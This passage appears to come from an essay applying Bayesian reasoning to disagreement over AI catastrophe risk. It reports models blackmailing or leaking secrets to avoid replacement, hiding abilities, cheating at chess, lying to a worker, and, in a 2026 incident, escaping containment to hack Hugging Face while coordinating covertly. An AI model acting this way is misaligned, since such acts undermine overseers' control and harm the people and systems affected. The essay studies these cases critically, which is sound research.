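Most questions about AI progress were weak cruxes. The median participant in both camps said their estimate of the risk would not change if AI systems wrote published review articles and popular apps by themselves, or if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030. The sceptics thought some advances more likely than the concerned participants did. They gave a 20% chance of AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, against 10% in the concerned camp, and a 70% chance of the advance in AI coding that they were asked about, against 65%.

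Both camps already expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, to AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Suppose a catastrophe cannot happen without such AI. Someone who learned that it was certain to arrive should then divide her probability of catastrophe by her previous probability that it would arrive:

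$$\frac{20\%}{0.88}\approx22.7\%\qquad\frac{0.12\%}{0.90}\approx0.13\%$$

Becoming certain that powerful AI is coming would raise the concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe by less than 3 percentage points and the sceptic's by about 0.01. This kind of catastrophe requires powerful AI, but both participants also expect powerful AI in most futures without a catastrophe.

Evidence about the speed of AI progress could matter more to a sceptic whose low estimate of risk depends on slow progress. Suppose she gives AI a 5% chance of escaping human control this century, and a 2.4% chance of a catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 0.12%. (These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts from the study.) If rapid progress raised the first probability to 50%, her overall estimate would rise tenfold, to 1.2%. If she became certain that AI would escape, it would rise to 2.4%. Another sceptic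 might reach the same 0.12% from a 60% chance of escape and a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe if AI escapes. Even certainty about escape would raise his estimate only to 0.2%.

The type of progress matters too. After the METR question, one of the better questions for reducing disagreement was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly all participants thought this would be a bad sign, because they could hardly imagine it happening unless AI had learned to improve itself. Such a fall would therefore be evidence about how well people could keep up with AI and correct their mistakes, as well as about how fast AI was improving.

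A run of impressive new models can be strong evidence that powerful AI will arrive early but weak evidence that it will cause a catastrophe. Two people can agree about when it will arrive and still disagree about what goals it would have and whether anyone could stop it.

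## How opposing theories of AI read the same findings

People's beliefs about what powerful AI would aim at, and whether anyone could control it, affect how they interpret existing AI systems. Two background theories matter most here, and their proponents have explained both at length.

### Unintended aims and normal technology

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI will by default pursue aims its makers did not intend. Developers train an AI by adjusting a huge set of numbers until its outputs look right, rather than by writing aims into it. In the book's online supplement, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that this can only train for nice behaviour on the surface. They compare it with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes. Prehistoric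 humans did so fairly well, but their descendants invented birth control. An AI could likewise be helpful in ordinary conditions and pursue something else once it had more power. Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers will get only one try, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the other theory in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly and people to control it, as happened with electricity and the internet. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and work practices. Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations will trust AI with important decisions only after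 it has done well at less important ones. They expect people to stay in control by auditing and monitoring AI systems, limiting what the systems can access, and adding automatic cut-offs. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions, the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is.

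The unintended-aims theory and the normal-technology theory are not exact opposites, since an AI could have aims nobody intended and still be under control. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that present models are mostly helpful, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe the dispute, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they want to give those systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in getting the aims right and want instead to keep the systems from gaining power.

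### Well-behaved models

Most people who use chatbots find them helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is weak evidence of safety, because an AI that deeply wanted to help and an AI with strange drives that usually coincide with helpfulness would both behave well in ordinary use. They also give little weight to a model saying it is friendly, because developers trained it until it said so.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Such plots, they say, are what the unintended-aims theory would most naturally predict. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares to someone who suspects a colleague of bringing poisoned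 cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with a plot, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of one.

A generous colleague and a poisoner would both bring cookies, so the cookies have a likelihood ratio of about 1, and whether we trust the colleague depends on the prior. We do trust the colleague because we know that poisoners are extremely rare, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Barnett and colleagues have a stronger point when they say that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and fixed problems, since this might not have happened. But one would also expect it if training improves behaviour on the surface and leaves deeper aims uncertain.

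Narayanan and Kapoor's theory also gives a reason to treat good behaviour as weak evidence about a model's aims. They say that developers would quickly shut down and redesign a system that broke the law to carry out an errand. If they are right, the models in wide use have already been screened for such behaviour, and people should expect them to behave well in ordinary use whichever theory they hold. Suppose good behaviour has a probability of 0.95 if a model has unintended aims and 0.99 if it does not. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the model had such aims would lower that estimate only to about 19% after seeing it behave well.

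### Laboratory reports of deception

In *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic researchers gave AI models harmless business goals at invented firms, then either threatened to replace the models or gave the firm a new direction that conflicted with those goals. Models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. They often did so despite direct orders not to.

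Yudkowsky and Soares list results like these alongside other alarming cases, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that hid its abilities and left itself secret notes, and a later incident in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They say the cases look just like what their theory predicts. They look for evidence in strange and high-pressure situations because ordinary use cannot reveal a model's aims.

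Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same list. They think the cases support a theory of human drives rather than alien ones, because people also blackmail, cheat and hold antisemitic views. They add that such behaviour is rare. The comparison with people is a good objection to the word "alien", but a weaker reason to think the risk is low. An AI that learned blackmail from human examples may still have aims its makers did not intend, and human drives would be dangerous in a system much more powerful than any person.

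Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, which they consider an important engineering problem. They say developers already test for it, and can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it.

These readings all assume that the experiments found deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, questions that assumption. It compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented another chimpanzee, Nim, signing and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realizing it.

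Summerfield and colleagues think many scheming studies repeat these mistakes by relying on anecdotes, lacking proper control conditions and clear criteria for scheming, and too readily describing models as having beliefs and intentions. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired an online worker and lied to him to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested the website and browsed it for the model. In another study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers and then presented those answers as evidence that models may hide their abilities. The blackmail scenario left the model no other way to reach its goal.

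They also ask how much of the alarm comes from the test's scenario. Wavering would sound dangerous in a model told to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, but not in a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, even though both have received conflicting instructions.

Their criticism is about the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model with hidden aims would blackmail someone in 80% of runs of a contrived scenario, and a model playing a role would do so in 60%. Seeing blackmail then favors hidden aims by a ratio of only 1.3. If a control experiment showed that a role-playing model would blackmail in only 10% of runs, the ratio would be 8. Without the control, people who are worried about AI should give the report less weight, but people who are not worried should not treat it as a reason for confidence.

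Some of the results are stronger than others. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Anthropic reports that Claude misbehaved more when it said a scenario was real than when it said the scenario was a test. This is some evidence against the idea that Claude was only playing along, although a model playing a role might also say the scenario was real.

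The number of alarming reports depends partly on how many people look for them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Claude appears so often in their examples because Anthropic is the only company setting up the relevant experiments. Summerfield and colleagues worry that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who already fear AI and may read too much into the results. But they say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

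Anthropic has since attributed the blackmail mainly to training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). This explanation fits both theories, because training gave the model a tendency its makers did not intend, and the makers then found a likely cause and tried to correct it. It would be more informative to know whether the correction still works in situations unlike those Anthropic tested.

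### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security weaknesses. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and that a model it used only for internal research was mainly responsible.

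Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident. They concentrated on how the AI agents had used a secret message board to work together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier (CyberScoop, 2026), so their analysis was not an independent check of how it began.

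People soon disagreed about what the incident showed. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, recalls disapprovingly that some saw it as confirming the warnings about powerful AI and thought it might even end the debate with sceptics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read account of three successive "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account dangerously misleading, and Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed. But Seth also said that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing environments needed to improve a great deal.

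Others considered the attack an ordinary security failure. In *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026), Constantin reports that researchers found it noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. In the Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that language models are getting good at finding security flaws, which helps defenders as well as attackers. He thinks OpenAI told the story in a way that made its technology seem powerful. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues want investigators to focus on how OpenAI designed the environment and what its managers decided. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

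These readings come from people other than those who proposed the two theories, and many of the facts fit both. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack for Hugging Face, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The models were looking for the answers to their test. That may reassure someone who feared malice, but the unintended-aims theory requires only that a system pursue a goal in ways its makers did not want. The weak isolation and missed warnings, by contrast, look like familiar failures of engineering and management.

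OpenAI's instructions also make the incident harder to interpret. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, OpenAI had told the models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". As with the contrived laboratory scenarios, this made an attack more likely whatever the models' general tendencies were. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, but its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

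### A contained incident in numbers

A small network can show how the same incident could make one person more worried and another less. Suppose that in a given year an AI system breaks out of its test environment and people contain it before it does lasting damage. The probability of such an incident depends on whether the risk from AI is high or low and on which theory is right. These numbers are invented:

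| Probability of a contained incident | If the risk is high | If the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| On the unintended-aims theory | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| On the normal-technology theory | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Under the unintended-aims theory, an incident is an early sign of worse to come. The numbers for the normal-technology theory are based on the assumptions that developers make a technology safe by catching failures and that more failures would stay hidden in a high-risk world. Under these assumptions, a contained incident is mildly reassuring, as the contained breakdown in Plous's study was to supporters of nuclear power.

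Rosa thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high and is 90% confident in the unintended-aims theory. She gives the incident a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 if the risk is high and 0.24 if it is low. Sam thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk is high and is 10% confident in the theory, so his figures are 0.35 and 0.56. Her likelihood ratio is about 3.1 and his is about 0.6.

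| | Before | After an incident | After a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's probability that the risk is high | 20% | 44% | 8% |
| Sam's probability that the risk is high | 1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Rosa and Sam have diverged, but this is not belief polarization in the strict sense, because both began by thinking the risk was probably low.

The divergence depends on Rosa and Sam having very different confidence in the theories. With these numbers, anyone who gives the unintended-aims theory more than a one-in-three chance should become more worried. If Rosa had given it 60% and Sam 40%, both would have become more worried, with Rosa rising to 29% and Sam to 1.1%.

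It also depends on treating the theories and the risk as separate questions, which is unrealistic. A sceptic may think that a catastrophe is likely only if the unintended-aims theory is right. Suppose Sam gives high risk an 8% chance on that theory and about 0.2% on the normal-technology theory. His overall estimate is still 1%, but the incident now raises it to 1.2%, because most of the risk he recognizes comes from the theory on which an incident is a bad sign. So a sceptic who says that a contained incident reassures him should also be able to say what kind of catastrophe he had in mind.

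Rosa and Sam would eventually agree if they saw enough incidents. The four combinations of theory and risk predict incidents at different rates, so a long enough record would show which combination is right. If there were an incident every year, and the years were independent, Sam's original estimate of 1% would fall for three years and then begin to rise, passing 50% in the 24th year. Their disagreement could therefore last longer than the time people have to make decisions about AI.

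### The argument for rational disagreement

The case that people can rationally disagree about AI risk, even after sharing their evidence, has three premises:

1. The evidence hardly discriminates between high and low risk, or what it shows depends on a disputed background theory.
2. Both sides' priors are defensible, including their confidence in those theories.
3. Both sides update on the evidence without error.

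All three findings give the first premise some support. Good behaviour in ordinary use is likely under both theories, the laboratory reports often lack controls, and people disagree about what the Hugging Face incident meant. In the forecasting study, too, most likelihood ratios were close to 1.

But evidence that is weak now could become stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that observations will settle the differences between the worldviews, yet they call catastrophic misalignment speculative because research might show whether the danger is real. Both statements could be true if research gave good answers that one camp refused to accept, but then at least one side would probably be making a mistake. The first premise is therefore plausible for the evidence so far, but it gives no reason to expect better experiments to be useless.

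The second premise is harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor say that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. If they are right, neither Sam's 1% nor Rosa's 20% has a proper basis, and people are left to choose between analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on evolution, and Narayanan and Kapoor on earlier technologies. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through genes, while AI training adjusts every part of the network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. Someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will probably condemn it too.

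This is a serious objection to the evolutionary analogy, though children do not always turn out as their parents intended either. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because an AI system might try to escape human control and a generator cannot. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that speculative risks deserve less priority. Each analogy gives some reason to take its theory seriously, but none seems strong enough to justify 90% confidence by itself. Rosa and Sam diverged only because they were about that confident in opposite theories.

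### Theories that fit every outcome

The most common doubt about the third premise is that people adjust their theory to fit whatever happens. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of this. They say the two did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would make them act friendly, and then claimed their theory had always been compatible with the results.

In Bayesian terms, a theory that makes an outcome and its opposite equally probable gains no support from either. If its rival predicts no better, someone who holds the theory can keep her prior but should not become more confident. So the charge, if correct, cancels any support that Yudkowsky and Soares claim from the alarming cases, but it does not show that their theory is false. Barnett and colleagues go further and call the theory implausible for lack of evidence, which is a claim about the prior. A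 commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objects to their insistence that only empirical evidence can count. Good theoretical arguments can also support a prior.

The charge that the theory is untestable also conflicts somewhat with the rest of the essay. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this has not happened. If so, the theory made a testable prediction that failed. They could reply that the theory was testable as most people would understand it, and became untestable only when its defenders explained the failure away.

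Yudkowsky and Soares treat good and bad behaviour differently, which can be reasonable. Suppose a model behaves well on a test with probability 0.9 if it has unintended aims and 0.99 if it does not. Bad behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of unintended aims, while good behaviour has a ratio of about 0.91. One bad result is much stronger evidence than one good result because training pushes models towards good behaviour. But it is a mistake to remember only the bad results, since about 24 good results cancel one bad result if the tests are independent.

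Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that lessons from current models may not carry over to smarter systems. If they discount good behaviour for this reason, they should discount alarming behaviour too.

Sceptics face a similar charge. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. If that counts as normal, it is hard to say what would count as abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare progress in AI to climbing a mountain with many false summits, because each time a system passes a test, people discover what the test failed to measure. This is often true, but a sceptic could say it about any achievement.

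Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they always meant "normal" to include technologies as transformative as electricity, and that they have made predictions that would weaken their theory if they turned out wrong. They expect slow adoption in high-stakes work. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that it is hard to say exactly what would count as a meaningful difference. But like the forecasters' questions about AI progress, these predictions mainly test how capable AI will become and how fast it will spread, not how dangerous it will be.

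### Signs of bias

Both sides have motives that could distort their judgement. Researchers who fear AI want to find warning signs, and companies that sell it want to look both powerful and trustworthy. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that many people accept Narayanan and Kapoor's theory because they would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing that wish. Group loyalty could also explain why people in the same camp interpret events similarly. Having a motive does not show that someone has updated badly, although some habits would show this.

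One mistake is never stating likelihoods in advance. After the Hugging Face incident, anyone could say that it was what their theory predicted. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Those warnings show foresight, but a likelihood ratio also requires an estimate of how probable such an incident would be if the overall risk were low. The participants in the forecasting study did commit themselves in advance on related questions, and most expected to change their minds only a little. Someone who now treats the incident as decisive should be able to explain why it was so much more informative than the events those forecasters considered.

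People may also make the mistake of counting both an outcome and its opposite as support for the same view. An incident gives Rosa reason to worry more only if a year without one would have reassured her. If she would also have become more worried after a quiet year, because she thought the AI was hiding its intentions, her reasoning was unsound. Similarly, if a contained incident reassures Sam that control works, he has to accept that a quiet year would have made him slightly more worried. If he would have taken the quiet year as evidence that control works too, he has made the same mistake.

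The third sign is that a person's beliefs drift in a direction they could have predicted. By the martingale property, Rosa should not expect next year's safety research to make her more worried on average. If she does, either her present estimate is too low or she expects to give alarming results too much weight. Dorst's defence of ambiguous evidence might excuse a small drift, but only if she judges accurately which studies are sound. She and Sam could check for all three signs by writing down in advance how far the next incident, or the next quiet year, would change their estimates.
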